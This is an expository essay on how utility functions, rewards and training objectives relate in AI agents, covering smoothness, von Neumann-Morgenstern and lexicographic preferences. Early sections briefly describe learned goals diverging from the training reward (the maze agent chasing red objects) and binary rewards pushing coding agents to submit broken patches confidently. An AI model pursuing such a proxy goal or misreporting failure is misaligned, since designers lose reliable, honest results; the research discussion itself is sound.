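# Smooth utility functions as models of AI agents, and the limits of gradient-based training

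## The four functions that get called an agent's objective

A utility function gives each outcome a number, with higher numbers for preferred outcomes. Economists and decision theorists use such functions to describe the choices of people and firms. Researchers in AI alignment, the field that studies how to make AI systems do what their designers intend, borrowed the idea, and in many of their arguments they treat an artificial agent as maximising a utility function. They often also assume, sometimes without saying so, that the function is smooth, meaning that its derivative exists and is continuous everywhere, so neither its value nor its slope jumps.

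Engineers also care about smoothness because they use derivatives to train AI systems. Most current systems are neural networks, which are very long formulas with adjustable numbers called parameters. Training changes the parameters in many small steps, using a derivative to choose the direction of each step. Learning this way doesn't guarantee that an agent has a smooth utility function, because training differentiates a function of the parameters, while the utility function in the alignment argument takes outcomes as its input. People also use the word "objective" for at least two other functions.

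### A coding agent with two methods

A coding agent, for example, is a language model that receives a bug report, edits the program and submits a patch. It learns by reinforcement learning, making many attempts and getting a numerical reward for each. The reward is 1 if the patched program passes every test in the developers' test suite and 0 otherwise, so a patch that passes 49 of 50 tests gets the same reward as one that passes none. *CodeLift* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes this all-or-nothing reward as a standard recipe for training software agents.

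Now suppose that only one decision in the attempt matters. The agent can use method A, which succeeds 80% of the time, or method B, which succeeds 30% of the time. (A might be "reproduce the bug before editing anything", and B "edit at once".) The agent picks A with probability $p$. Training can change $p$ but leaves the two success rates alone. The expected reward is therefore

$$0.8\,p + 0.3\,(1-p) = 0.3 + 0.5\,p.$$

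Real agents make thousands of decisions per attempt, but this toy already contains all four functions.

### The four functions

| Function | Input | In the coding example |
|---|---|---|
| Designers' utility, $U_D$ | outcomes | how good the repaired software really is |
| Reward, $r$ | an action or a finished attempt | 1 if all tests pass, 0 otherwise |
| Training objective, $J$ | the parameters $\theta$ | $0.3 + 0.5\,p$, where $p$ depends on $\theta$ |
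| The finished agent's utility, $U_A$ | outcomes | any function that fits the agent's choices |

The designers' utility covers whatever the designers care about, such as whether the bug stays fixed next month and whether a colleague can read the patch. The agent never observes some of this. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022), which studies mathematically when reward can express a goal, defines the designer's preferences over probability distributions on histories of what the designer observes, and it allows the designer to observe more than the agent does.

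During training, people can supply the reward directly as feedback, or a program can compute it. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) explains that engineers either write that program by hand or train a network to predict how a human would rate the behaviour. In both cases the reward is a stand-in for the designers' utility. In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) argue that an agent should treat the reward as evidence about what the designer wants, because the designer had particular training situations in mind and the agent will meet new ones. Even in a familiar situation, the reward can differ widely from the designers' utility. The coding agent earns 0 whether it admits it can't fix the bug or confidently submits a broken patch, but few designers are indifferent between the two. According to *Training Long-Context, Multi-Turn Software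 Engineering Agents with Reinforcement Learning* (2025), the binary reward encourages agents to submit a patch "at any cost", although a deployed agent should recognise that it sometimes needs to abstain.

The training objective is the expected reward, written as a function of the parameters:

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \pi_\theta}\,[\,r(\tau)\,].$$

Here $\tau$ is one complete attempt and $\pi_\theta$ is the policy, the rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. If rewards also arrive during an attempt, $r(\tau)$ is their sum, often with a discount on later ones. Whether training climbs this function has to be checked for each algorithm. *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (2020) contains a case in which two versions of one algorithm, different only in a statistical correction for how the samples were generated, learn from the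 same feedback and converge to different solutions. Many systems also add auxiliary tasks or reweight their losses, which makes it even harder to tell from the code what function, if any, the algorithm optimises.

The last function, $U_A$, is the utility of the finished agent. Nobody writes it down, so an observer has to infer it from the agent's choices, and there may be no useful one to infer. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk et al., 2019) gives a thought experiment that shows why $U_A$ can differ from the reward. An agent trains in mazes where every door is red, and it earns 1 for reaching a door and 0 otherwise. Its operators then move it to mazes with blue doors and some red objects that aren't doors. There it might go to the doors, head competently for the red objects, or flounder. The training reward is the same in all three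 cases, but if the agent heads for the red objects, "1 for reaching something red" describes its choices better than that reward does.

This is possible because, in the standard set-up, the policy picks each action without access to the reward, which the training algorithm uses afterwards to adjust the parameters. The essay *Utility ≠ Reward*, adapted from a 2019 talk on the same research, makes this point. Any number of utility functions can fit the resulting behaviour. *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (2023) defines a "training-compatible goal set" as all the reward functions under which the trained agent's action is the best one in every state it visited during training. For an agent rewarded for reaching a coin at the end of each level of the video game CoinRun, that set contains both "reach the coin" and "reach the end of the level".

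Hubinger and colleagues split the fourth function further, into a behavioural objective and a mesa-objective. The behavioural objective is the one an observer would recover from behaviour alone, which is what $U_A$ means here. The mesa-objective is the criterion inside the network by which it searches through possible plans or outputs, if it runs such a search at all. A bottle cap trivially has a behavioural objective (1 if it does what it does, 0 otherwise), but it has no mesa-objective because it doesn't search.

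The literature uses "reward" and "utility" inconsistently for these functions, so two writers can both say that an agent maximises expected utility and mean different things. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) calls the designer's preferences over outcomes a "reward function", $r^*$, and the agent optimises a proxy for it, $\hat r$. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) uses "utility function" only for the score of a whole trajectory, which is the second row of the table, and calls $J$ "expected utility". *Utility ≠ Reward* uses "utility" for the goal that the trained system pursues, which is in the fourth row.

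### Stochastic policies and gradient ascent

A stochastic policy gives every available action a probability and then draws one action at random according to those probabilities. A language model, for example, assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text at each step, and the program samples one. The coding agent's policy needs only one parameter, $\theta$, and the agent picks A with probability $p = 1/(1+e^{-\theta})$. At $\theta = 0$ it picks A half the time, and at $\theta = 2$ about 88% of the time. A slight change in $\theta$ changes $p$ slightly, although the agent still uses either A or B on any one attempt. In lecture slides on reinforcement learning, Kang contrasts this with the epsilon-greedy rule, under which the agent usually takes the action with the highest estimated value and occasionally takes a random one. Under that rule, an arbitrarily small change in an estimate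 can swap the top two actions and make the probabilities jump.

Gradient ascent is the method for climbing $J$. The gradient $\nabla J(\theta)$ lists the derivatives of $J$, one for each parameter, and it points in the direction of steepest increase. Starting from some initial parameters, the algorithm repeats

$$\theta_{k+1} = \theta_k + \alpha\,\nabla J(\theta_k),$$

where $\alpha$ is a small positive step size. (Engineers who minimise a loss subtract the gradient instead and speak of gradient descent.) The algorithm uses only the slope at the current point. It can therefore come to rest on a hilltop that isn't the highest, or on flat ground. In practice it also works from an estimate of the gradient, because $J$ averages over far more possible attempts than anyone could run.

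### Grades of smoothness

People say "smooth" loosely, and an argument that needs one grade often gets only a weaker one. For a function $f$ on some set of inputs with a notion of distance, the usual grades are these:

1. Real-valued: $f$ gives each input a single real number. Preferences need to satisfy certain axioms before any such utility function exists.
2. Continuous: for each input $x$ and each tolerance $\varepsilon > 0$ there is a distance $\delta > 0$ such that every input closer to $x$ than $\delta$ has a value within $\varepsilon$ of $f(x)$. The function has no jumps.
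3. Lipschitz continuous: there is a fixed $K$ with $|f(x)-f(y)| \le K\,\|x-y\|$ for all $x$ and $y$. The function $\sqrt{x}$ on the interval from 0 to 1 is continuous but fails this, since it becomes infinitely steep at 0.
4. Differentiable: near each point a linear function approximates $f$, with an error that shrinks faster than the distance. The function $|x|$ is Lipschitz but has a corner at 0, so it fails.
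5. Continuously differentiable: the derivative exists and is itself continuous. This is the plain meaning of "smooth" here, though in some branches of mathematics the word requires derivatives of every order.

The conditions on the list are not strictly ordered by strength. For example, $x^2$ is continuously differentiable on the whole real line but not Lipschitz, because its slope grows without limit. On a closed, bounded interval, however, every continuously differentiable function is Lipschitz.

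Optimisation papers add the term "$L$-smooth", which asks for more than grade 5. It means that the gradient is Lipschitz with constant $L$:

$$\|\nabla f(x) - \nabla f(y)\| \le L\,\|x-y\|.$$

The condition ensures that the gradient at one point stays roughly correct nearby. If $f$ is $L$-smooth and the step size $\alpha$ is at most $1/L$, a step of exact gradient ascent raises $f$ by at least $\tfrac{\alpha}{2}\|\nabla f\|^2$. Without such an $L$, there may be no step size that is safe everywhere. For example, $-x^4$ is infinitely differentiable, but for any fixed step size, a step taken far enough from 0 overshoots the maximum and lands further from it than it started.

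### Why the domain has to be named

These grades are meaningful only once the inputs are specified. Suppose the outcomes are "all tests pass" and "some test fails". Every function on that set, or on any other finite set of separate outcomes, is continuous, because if $\delta$ is smaller than the shortest distance between two outcomes, no other outcome is close enough to break the condition. Calling the agent's utility continuous therefore tells us nothing about it. Every such function is even Lipschitz, with $K$ equal to the largest difference in value divided by the shortest distance. The ordinary derivative is undefined on such a set, because it requires other outcomes arbitrarily close to the one where it is taken.

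Expected utility is a function of lotteries (probability distributions over outcomes) rather than of outcomes. With two outcomes, a lottery is just a number $q$, the chance that all tests pass, and its expected utility is $q\,u(\text{pass}) + (1-q)\,u(\text{fail})$. This is a straight line in $q$, so it is smooth whatever the two utilities are. The continuity axiom of decision theory is also about lotteries. It assumes that for any best, middle and worst option, some mixture of the best and worst is exactly as good as the middle one. An agent can violate it even with only three outcomes, for instance by refusing every gamble that carries any chance of the worst.

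How smoothly utility changes also depends on how we measure distance. If the distance between two programs is the number of characters that differ, a single character can separate working software from useless software. Different programs are always at least one character apart, so continuity is again guaranteed, and only the size of $K$ is informative. If distance is measured in hours of users' time lost, the same utility may change quite gradually.

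### Smoothness does not carry over

The coding agent's reward takes two values with nothing between them. Its training objective is nevertheless smooth, because $\theta$ never touches the reward. If there are finitely many possible attempts,

$$J(\theta) = \sum_\tau P_\theta(\tau)\,r(\tau),$$

and the rewards in this sum are constants. Only the probabilities depend on $\theta$, so $J$ is as smooth as they are. What smooths the objective is the agent's own randomness, and that says nothing about how the designers, or the finished agent, value outcomes.

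Without randomness in the agent's choice, $J$ can be discontinuous. For example, if the agent uses A whenever $\theta > 0$ and B otherwise, $J$ jumps from 0.3 to 0.8 at $\theta = 0$. A smoother reward, such as one that falls gradually with the running time of the patched program, would not remove the jump as long as A and B still earn different average rewards.

The designers' utility and the reward can differ just as easily. Designers of a self-driving car may regard any collision as far worse than any near miss, which makes their utility discontinuous at zero distance, and still train the car on a reward that declines smoothly as the gap to the next vehicle closes. A smooth $J$ also implies little about $U_A$. The maze agent's choices could fit a utility that jumps from 0 to 1 on contact with something red, even if its policy were stochastic and its training objective smooth. Conversely,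 a hand-written heating controller that minimises the squared deviation from 20 degrees acts on a smooth utility without any gradient training.

### Questions to put to the claim

When someone asserts that an agent "optimises a smooth utility function", these are worth asking:

- Which of the four functions is it? If the evidence is that training used gradients, the evidence concerns $J$.
- What are its inputs (outcomes, lotteries, attempts or parameters), and what makes two of them close?
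- Which grade of smoothness does the argument use? A bound on how far behaviour can shift may need a Lipschitz constant, and an actual number for it, where the evidence supports only continuity.
- Does "optimises" mean that training selected the system for a high score, or that the system itself searches for high-scoring options? Bottle caps satisfy the first reading.
- Does the function describe the agent only in situations like those in training, or in new ones as well?
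- Whose utility is it, and when? The essay *What are we assuming about utility functions?* separates four hypotheses that tend to travel together: that the first artificial general intelligence will behave as if it maximises some utility function, that systems far beyond human ability will do so more and more, that utility functions are a useful model of human preferences, and that a person's values would converge to one after enough reflection. Evidence for one of these may be no evidence for another.
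- What behaviour would show the claim to be false? Some utility function fits any behaviour whatever, so a claim with content has to say which functions it rules out.

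## Checking whether the preferences have a single numerical utility

Smoothness is a property of functions, so before checking for it we need to know whether any utility function represents the preferences. This check is needed for the designers' utility $U_D$ and the finished agent's utility $U_A$, but not for the reward or the training objective, which are numerical by construction.

In *Models in Microeconomic Theory*, Osborne and Rubinstein (2023) treat preferences as an individual's answers to a questionnaire about which alternative they prefer in every possible pair. The answers rank the alternatives but don't show how strongly the individual prefers one to another. Write $p \succsim q$ for "$p$ is at least as good as $q$", $p \succ q$ for "strictly better" and $p \sim q$ for "equally good". A function $u$ represents the preferences if $u(p) \ge u(q)$ exactly when $p \succsim q$.

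### The von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem

In 1947 the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern gave conditions under which preferences over lotteries amount to maximising the expected value of one number. Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025), in *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, state the four axioms as follows, for any lotteries $p$, $q$ and $r$:

- Completeness: $p \succsim q$ or $q \succsim p$ (both, if they are equally good).
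- Transitivity: if $p \succsim q$ and $q \succsim r$, then $p \succsim r$.
- Independence: for any $\alpha$ from 0 up to but not including 1, $\alpha p + (1-\alpha) q \succsim \alpha p + (1-\alpha) r$ exactly when $q \succsim r$. Mixing the same third lottery into both options, in the same proportion, never changes which is better.
- Continuity: if $p \succsim q \succsim r$, some $\alpha$ between 0 and 1 makes $\alpha p + (1-\alpha) r \sim q$.

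Preferences satisfy all four if and only if there is a function $u$ from outcomes to real numbers such that

$$p \succsim q \iff \sum_o p(o)\,u(o) \ \ge\ \sum_o q(o)\,u(o).$$

The function is unique except for the choice of zero and unit, so $u$ and $au+b$ with $a>0$ describe the same agent.

We can construct $u$ for a coding agent with three possible outcomes, from best to worst: a working fix, an honest admission of failure, and a broken patch. Set $u(\text{fix}) = 1$ and $u(\text{broken}) = 0$. By continuity, some gamble between the fix and the broken patch is as good as admitting failure. If that gamble has a 40% chance of the fix, then $u(\text{admit}) = 0.4$. Take a lottery with equal chances of the fix and the admission. By independence, we can replace the admission with its equivalent gamble, which gives a $0.5 + 0.5 \times 0.4 = 0.7$ chance of the fix and otherwise a broken patch.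 Every lottery reduces in this way to a gamble between the fix and the broken patch, and the agent prefers whichever gamble has the higher chance of the fix.

Completeness and transitivity put all the lotteries in one ranking, and continuity lets real numbers represent that ranking. Independence lets those numbers be chosen so that each lottery's number is the probability-weighted average of its outcomes' numbers. For example, an agent that scores each gamble on money by its mean minus its variance satisfies the other three axioms but violates independence. Its scores rank the gambles, but they are not averages of numbers assigned to the individual outcomes. Whether a competent agent has to satisfy the axioms is a separate dispute.

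### Any ranking of countably many outcomes has a utility

Setting lotteries aside for now, if an agent ranks outcomes completely and transitively, and the outcomes are countable, then a utility always exists. Countable means that the outcomes can be listed as $x_1, x_2, x_3, \dots$, possibly without end. Dean's lecture slides, *Utility Maximization 2*, build the utility by going down this list. The first outcome, $x_1$, gets the number 0. If the next outcome ties with an earlier one, it gets the same number. If it beats all the earlier ones, it gets 1 more than the highest number so far, and if it loses to all of them, it gets 1 less than the lowest. Otherwise it gets the number halfway between those of the earlier outcomes ranked just above and just below it. Because there is always a number between any two different numbers, the earlier ones never need to be revised.

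Everything a computer can output as a finite file belongs to a countable set, so this covers a lot. It even covers many strict priorities. Suppose an agent ranks patches first by the number of failing tests, $f$, and uses the running time in seconds, $t$, only to break ties. The function

$$u = -f - \frac{t}{1+t}$$

represents this ranking, since the second term never reaches 1 and so can never make up for an extra failing test.

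Completeness and transitivity do not guarantee a numerical utility when the outcomes form a continuum. Varma (1989), in *Where Utility Functions Do Not Exist*, found that finance textbooks, including one by Fama and Miller, wrongly claimed that these two axioms guarantee a utility on $n$-dimensional space. Preferences that satisfy both axioms can lack a utility only if there is a continuum of outcomes or the preferences are over lotteries. Lotteries make this possible even with only two or three outcomes, because probabilities vary continuously.

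### Lexicographic preferences on the unit square

The standard counterexample, which the economist Gerard Debreu gave in 1954, is a lexicographic preference. Let each outcome be a point $(a,b)$ with both coordinates between 0 and 1. For a self-driving car, $a$ could be a safety score and $b$ a speed score. The agent prefers the point with the higher $a$ or, if the $a$ values are equal, the point with the higher $b$. This ranking is complete and transitive. Suppose some function $u$ represents it.

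1. For each value of $a$, the point $(a,1)$ is better than $(a,0)$, so $u(a,1) > u(a,0)$. Between these two numbers lies an interval of positive length. Call it $I_a$.
2. If $a < a'$, then $(a',0)$ is better than $(a,1)$, so $u(a',0) > u(a,1)$. The whole of $I_{a'}$ lies above the whole of $I_a$, and the intervals never overlap.
3. Every interval of positive length contains a rational number (a fraction of whole numbers). Pick one from each $I_a$. Since the intervals don't overlap, different values of $a$ get different rationals.
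4. So there are at least as many rationals as there are numbers between 0 and 1. But the rationals are countable and the numbers between 0 and 1 are not. The function $u$ can't exist.

The proof never assumes that $u$ is continuous, so allowing jumps doesn't help. No utility exists because the first criterion can take uncountably many values, each needing its own interval. In general, when each criterion is numerical and can take at least two values, a utility exists if and only if every criterion except the last has countably many values (Zheng, *A Note on Utility Representations of Lexicographic Preferences*). The patch ranking meets this condition because the number of failing tests is a whole number.

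A real car's computer would store the safety score with limited precision, perhaps in 64 bits, so a utility exists in that case too. But it may not fit in a single 64-bit number, because two 64-bit scores can produce up to $2^{128}$ distinct ranks and a 64-bit number can take at most $2^{64}$ values.

### Hausner's theorem

An agent also has lexicographic preferences if it violates only the continuity axiom of expected utility theory. Hausner proved in 1954 that preferences satisfying completeness, transitivity and independence can be represented by vectors. Each outcome gets a list of numbers $(u_1, \dots, u_d)$. The agent takes the expected value of each entry and compares the resulting lists lexicographically, so the first entry that differs decides. When $d = 1$, this is the von Neumann-Morgenstern representation.

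In *An Overview of Lexicographic Choice Under Uncertainty*, Blume, Brandenburger and Dekel (1989) sketch why this works for $n$ outcomes. Lotteries over $n$ outcomes fill a space of $n-1$ dimensions, since the last probability follows from the others. We collect all the differences $p - q$ for which the agent strictly prefers $p$ to $q$. Because of independence, some flat surface through the origin has all these differences on it or on one side of it, and the direction perpendicular to the surface gives $u_1$. Differences on the surface are ties in $u_1$, so we repeat the step within the surface to get $u_2$, and so on. Each step reduces the dimension by at least one, so there are at most $n-1$ levels.

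Shakerinava and colleagues state the theorem with a finite number of levels, $d$, for any set of outcomes, but according to Blume and colleagues, an infinite set may need infinitely many levels without a further axiom. Russell (2020), in *Non-Archimedean Preferences Over Countable Lotteries*, represents preferences over lotteries with infinitely many possible outcomes by sequences that can have further entries after the first infinitely many.

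The vectors can be changed in more ways than a single utility can without changing any choice. One can rescale any level or add a multiple of a higher-priority level to a lower one. Adding any amount of a lower level to a higher one would break the priority.

### An infinitely bad outcome

The case that Shakerinava and colleagues develop has a single outcome, written $o^\dagger$, that no gain can compensate for. Their axiom, which they call Safety First, requires that for all lotteries $p$ and $q$ over the other, safe outcomes and for every $\varepsilon > 0$,

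$$\varepsilon\, o^\dagger + (1-\varepsilon)\, p \ \prec\ q.$$

Let $o^\dagger$ be "the agent deletes the customer records and all the backups", $p$ be "the bug is gone" and $q$ be "the bug stays". Continuity requires some $\alpha$ at which the gamble $\alpha p + (1-\alpha)o^\dagger$ is exactly as good as $q$. But the gamble is worse than $q$ for every $\alpha$ below 1, and better than $q$ at $\alpha = 1$, where it is just $p$. Since no $\alpha$ makes the two equally good, no single numerical utility can represent these preferences.

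If continuity still holds among the safe lotteries, two levels are enough. A safe outcome $o$ gets $(0, u'(o))$, where $u'$ is an ordinary utility, and the disaster gets $(-1, 0)$. The first entry of a lottery's expected utility is minus the chance of disaster, and the second is the contribution of the safe outcomes. The agent minimises the chance of disaster and considers the second entry only when comparing lotteries with the same chance of disaster. Economists had already applied this structure to bankruptcy. Blume and colleagues describe a scheme of Chipman's in which an investor first minimises the probability of ruin and then maximises expected wealth.

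An engineer who wants a single number might give the disaster a very large penalty instead. Say the bug staying is worth 0, fixing it is worth 1 and the disaster is worth $-1{,}000{,}000$. An attempt with probability $\varepsilon$ of disaster has expected utility

$$(1-\varepsilon)\cdot 1 - 1{,}000{,}000\,\varepsilon,$$

which is positive whenever $\varepsilon < 1/1{,}000{,}001$. Below roughly a one-in-a-million chance, the risk becomes worth taking.

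| Chance of disaster | Expected utility with the penalty | Agent with the penalty | Agent under Safety First |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | −9.00 | refuses | refuses |
| 1 in 2 million | +0.50 | attempts the fix | refuses |
| 1 in 1 billion | +0.999 | attempts the fix | refuses |

Small risks add up over many attempts. If each attempt has a 1 in 2 million chance of disaster, a million independent attempts have about a 39% chance of at least one. Increasing the penalty lowers the threshold but never removes it.

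If the set of options is finite and known in advance, a penalty on disaster risk can still reproduce every choice made under the strict priority. Let $\delta$ be the smallest non-zero difference in disaster risk between any two options, and $G$ the largest difference in what they otherwise achieve. Any penalty per unit of risk above $G/\delta$ is large enough. Shakerinava and colleagues accept that a simpler scalar reward may suffice when the environment is known and fixed. Their axiom matters most for preferences that must hold in environments nobody has listed.

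A strict priority on avoiding disaster also makes the agent reject valuable actions over tiny differences in risk. If fixing the bug carries a 2-in-a-trillion chance of disaster and leaving it alone carries a 1-in-a-trillion chance, the agent leaves it alone, however valuable the fix. Real options rarely have exactly equal risks, so the lower-priority objective would almost never affect the choice. Shakerinava and colleagues concede that objectives that truly can't be traded off may be less common in practice. People who call death incomparably bad still accept a small risk of it when they drive to the cinema. However, Blume and colleagues report the view that theorists assume continuity more for mathematical convenience than because behaviour supports it.

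Someone testing an agent could easily miss such a priority. The essay *VNM expected utility theory* proposes that the von Neumann-Morgenstern utility for a given context covers only preferences finitely comparable to the strongest ones in that context. An agent is then "indifferent" between two outcomes if it doesn't care enough about the difference to give up any probability of the important things. A single utility fitted to choices that include $o^\dagger$ would track the chance of disaster and treat the fixed and unfixed bug as equal. One fitted to choices in a sandbox where nothing can destroy the records would be the ordinary $u'$, which does not reflect the priority.

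### Incomplete preferences

An agent can also have preferences that don't rank every pair of options. Suppose the owners of a program care about speed and readability but have no view on how to trade one for the other. They score patch X at 0.9 for speed and 0.2 for readability, and patch Y at 0.3 and 0.8, and they don't prefer either one. They could consider the patches equally good, or they could have no ranking of them at all. Raising X's speed to 0.95 distinguishes the two cases. If the patches had been equally good, the owners would have to prefer the improved X to Y, so if they still don't, their preferences are incomplete.

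Von Neumann and Morgenstern conceded that a person may not always be able to decide between two alternatives. They thought a theory without the completeness assumption was possible, with a "many-dimensional vector concept of utility", but they didn't work it out. Aumann (1962) developed a theory parallel to theirs without that assumption in *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*.

A later theorem gives an exact representation. Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok (2004), in *Expected utility theory without the completeness axiom*, replace the single utility by a set $\mathcal{U}$ of utilities, with

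$$p \succsim q \iff \mathbb{E}_p[u] \ge \mathbb{E}_q[u] \ \text{ for every } u \in \mathcal{U}.$$

One lottery is at least as good as another only if its expected utility is at least as high under every utility in the set $\mathcal{U}$. For the owners, $\mathcal{U}$ can consist of the speed score and the readability score. A patch scoring 0.95 for speed and 0.85 for readability beats both X and Y. A coin flip between X and Y averages 0.6 for speed and 0.5 for readability, and it ranks neither above nor below either of them.

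Dubra and colleagues prove that such a set exists if the preferences are transitive, satisfy independence and meet a continuity condition stronger than von Neumann and Morgenstern's. This condition requires that if two sequences of lotteries converge to $p$ and $q$, and $p_n \succsim q_n$ at every step, then $p \succsim q$. The outcomes must form a compact set, such as a finite list or a closed, bounded range of amounts of money. Different sets can represent the same preferences. Adding the average of the speed and readability scores to $\mathcal{U}$ leaves the represented preferences unchanged, because if one lottery's expected scores for speed and readability are both at least as high as another's, so is the expected average.

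Both this representation and Hausner's use several numbers. In Hausner's, the numbers have an order of priority, and the first one that differs between two options determines their ranking, so a lexicographic agent ranks every pair. With a set of utilities, no number has priority, and the agent ranks one option at least as high as another only if every utility does, so some pairs may go unranked.

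Aumann looked for a single utility function that gives $p$ a higher expected utility than $q$ whenever $p \succ q$, and an equal one whenever $p \sim q$. In a correction published under the same title, Aumann (1964) withdrew one of the theorems as stated. It holds if finitely many linear functions define the preferences, or under a stronger continuity assumption. Dubra and colleagues show that, under their own conditions, a continuous function of this kind always exists, and they build it as a weighted sum of utilities from $\mathcal{U}$.

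But the implication holds in only one direction, so nobody can recover the preferences from the sum. The owners are not indifferent between X and Y, and they do not prefer the improved X to Y, yet speed plus readability gives X and Y 1.1 each and the improved X 1.15. An agent that maximises the sum will choose something its owners don't object to, but it will behave as though they had settled a trade-off they never considered. With different weights it will choose differently, with equal justification.

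Such gaps are likely in $U_D$, because "the designers" are usually a group. Dubra and colleagues give the example of a coalition that prefers only what every member accepts. Its preferences will be incomplete even when each member's are complete. An agent's preferences can also violate both axioms at once. *Elementary non-Archimedean utility theory* has a theorem for preferences that are continuous on some of the lotteries and treat others as incommensurably better or worse. The theorem also covers incomplete preferences.

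### Alexander's "Archimedean trap"

Alexander (2020), in *The Archimedean trap*, turns the limits of real numbers into an argument about AI. Real numbers have the Archimedean property: however small a positive step $r$ is, enough steps of that size will pass any target. The argument then runs:

1. Some tasks have outcomes $x_0, x_1, x_2, \dots$, each significantly better than the one before, and another outcome $y$ that is significantly better than all of them.
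2. Numerical rewards measure such a task accurately only if there is a fixed gap $r > 0$ such that one outcome is significantly worse than another exactly when its reward is lower by at least $r$.
3. In that case the reward for $x_n$ is at least $n r$ above the reward for $x_0$, and for large $n$ it passes the reward for $y$. So no assignment of real numbers is accurate.
4. An artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system with at least human breadth of ability, should be able to attempt such tasks. Reinforcement learning with real-number rewards therefore probably won't produce one.

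For a surgical robot, the $x$'s could be a series of bad procedures, each significantly worse than the last but all significantly better than killing the patient. Alexander offers mathematical theories as an example for anyone who doubts that surgery or music has this structure. Each theory in a series proves that the previous one is consistent, and $y$ proves that all of them together are consistent.

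The second step requires more than a correct ranking. The rewards $1 - 2^{-n}$ for $x_n$ and 2 for $y$ rank everything correctly. Alexander knows this but objects that the differences between successive $x_n$ shrink towards zero. The rewards for $x_{20}$ and $x_{21}$ would differ by less than one part in two million, and slight noise in the reward would hide that difference from a learner.

Someone who accepts the continuity axiom should reject the first step, at least if "significantly better" means that the successive improvements are equal in size. Suppose they are equal in the sense that, for every $n$, a $1/n$ chance of $x_n$, and otherwise $x_0$, is as good as $x_1$ for sure. Since $y$ is better than $x_n$, independence implies that a $1/n$ chance of $y$, and otherwise $x_0$, is better than $x_1$. So any chance of $y$, however small, is better than $x_1$, and no mixture of $y$ and $x_0$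 is as good as $x_1$, which violates continuity. The agent treats $y$ as infinitely good, the reverse of Safety First.

This argument doesn't apply to a finite agent, which never faces an endless series of outcomes. A language model that stops after at most a million tokens (pieces of text), drawn from a vocabulary of 100,000, can write fewer than $10^{5{,}000{,}001}$ different texts, so its outcomes can't form an infinite ascending series. Numbering the ranked outcomes 1, 2, 3 and so on, with tied outcomes sharing a number, gives a utility that separates every pair that isn't tied by at least $r = 1$. A countable set of outcomes wouldn't be enough to guarantee this, because Alexander's $x$'s and $y$ are countable and have a utility, but none with a fixed gap.

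Alexander cites the view that decisions usually concern composed actions, "where there are usually infinite possibilities". But there are only finitely many composed actions of bounded length, so this view answers the reply only if the agent has no limit on time or memory.

His other answer is an example with two buttons. The red button always gives a reward of 1. The blue button gives an infinite reward on its 1st, 2nd, 4th, 8th, 16th press and so on, and nothing in between. If the infinite reward is replaced by 1,000,000, the agent switches to red after the 1,048,576th blue press, because the next blue reward is another 1,048,576 presses away and pressing red that many times would give more. This switch is wrong by the original standard.

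A numerical reward works in this case if the agent's lifetime is bounded. At one press per second for a hundred years, the agent makes about 3.2 billion presses, so a blue reward of 10 billion is always worth waiting for if it will arrive within that lifetime. Alexander objects that raising the reward along with the waiting time only hard-codes the right actions, but a designer can choose a single constant larger than the number of presses in a lifetime without knowing the right actions.

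So the reply succeeds for finite agents, but the rewards it needs can differ too much in size for standard computer arithmetic. With three levels of priority, each 10 billion times as important as the next, the rewards would be 1, $10^{10}$ and $10^{20}$. In 64-bit floating-point arithmetic, adding 1 to $10^{20}$ changes nothing, and in 32-bit, even adding 1 to $10^{10}$ changes nothing. Alexander suggests either training on comparisons instead of numerical rewards, or using number systems that include infinite and infinitely small quantities. The simplest such system he considers, formal Laurent series, compares two numbers by the first coefficient at which they differ, much as Hausner's vectors are compared.

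The fourth step has a different weakness, because it infers the finished agent's abilities from the reward. A training program can give a reward of 1 for each correct answer to "which of these two theories is stronger?" and 0 for each wrong one. These rewards don't measure the strength of any theory, but a system could learn from them to rank theories that no real-valued scale with a fixed gap can measure.

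## Checking whether the utility is continuous and differentiable

If $u$ represents an agent's ranking of outcomes, so does $f(u)$ for every strictly increasing function $f$. One of these utility functions may have a jump or a kink where another has none, so a jump or kink in one of them may not reflect the preferences. We therefore have to check whether at least one utility function that represents the preferences is continuous or differentiable.

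### Continuous preferences

Preferences over outcomes are continuous if, whenever one outcome is better than another, every outcome close enough to the first is also better than every outcome close enough to the second. This differs from the continuity axiom for lotteries, which concerns probabilistic mixtures of outcomes and needs no measure of distance between them. In the 1950s Debreu proved that complete, transitive and continuous preferences can be represented by a continuous utility function if each outcome is a list of finitely many numbers. He also extended the result to more general sets of outcomes.

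*Variational Analysis of Preference Relations and Their Utility Representations* (Rockafellar, 2022) gives a simple construction for when more of anything is better. For example, if each patch to a program has a speed score and a readability score, the patches with two equal scores, $(t,t)$, serve as a scale for measuring the others.

1. To rate the patch $(0.9, 0.4)$, compare it with $(t,t)$ for different values of $t$. The measuring patch is worse at $t = 0.4$ and better at $t = 0.9$.
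2. Continuity rules out a direct switch from worse to better as $t$ rises, so at some $t$ in between the two patches are equally good.
3. That $t$ is the utility. If the owners of the program find $(0.9, 0.4)$ exactly as good as $(0.6, 0.6)$, its utility is 0.6.

Lexicographic preferences fail at the second step. If speed has strict priority, $(t,t)$ is worse than $(0.5, 0.8)$ for every $t$ up to 0.5 and better for every $t$ above it.

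Some preferences can be represented by a utility function, but not by a continuous one. Suppose an agent cares only about whether a web service answers within 100 milliseconds, so its utility is 1 for times up to 100 ms and 0 for longer ones. All times above 100 ms are equally bad, however close they are to 100 ms, and 100 ms itself is strictly better. Every utility function that represents this ranking therefore jumps at 100 ms, and relabelling the utility values can change the height of the jump but can't remove it.

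### Kinks that relabelling can and can't remove

*Payoff Kinks in Preferences Over Lotteries* (Machina, 2000) lists sources of kinks, the most common of which is income tax. Suppose the rate is 20% on income up to 50,000 and 40% on anything above, and a person's utility is her income after tax. As a function of income before tax, this utility has slope 0.8 below 50,000 and 0.6 above, so it has a kink at 50,000. If she only ever chooses between guaranteed incomes, we can remove the kink by using income before tax as her utility instead, because it ranks those incomes in the same order.

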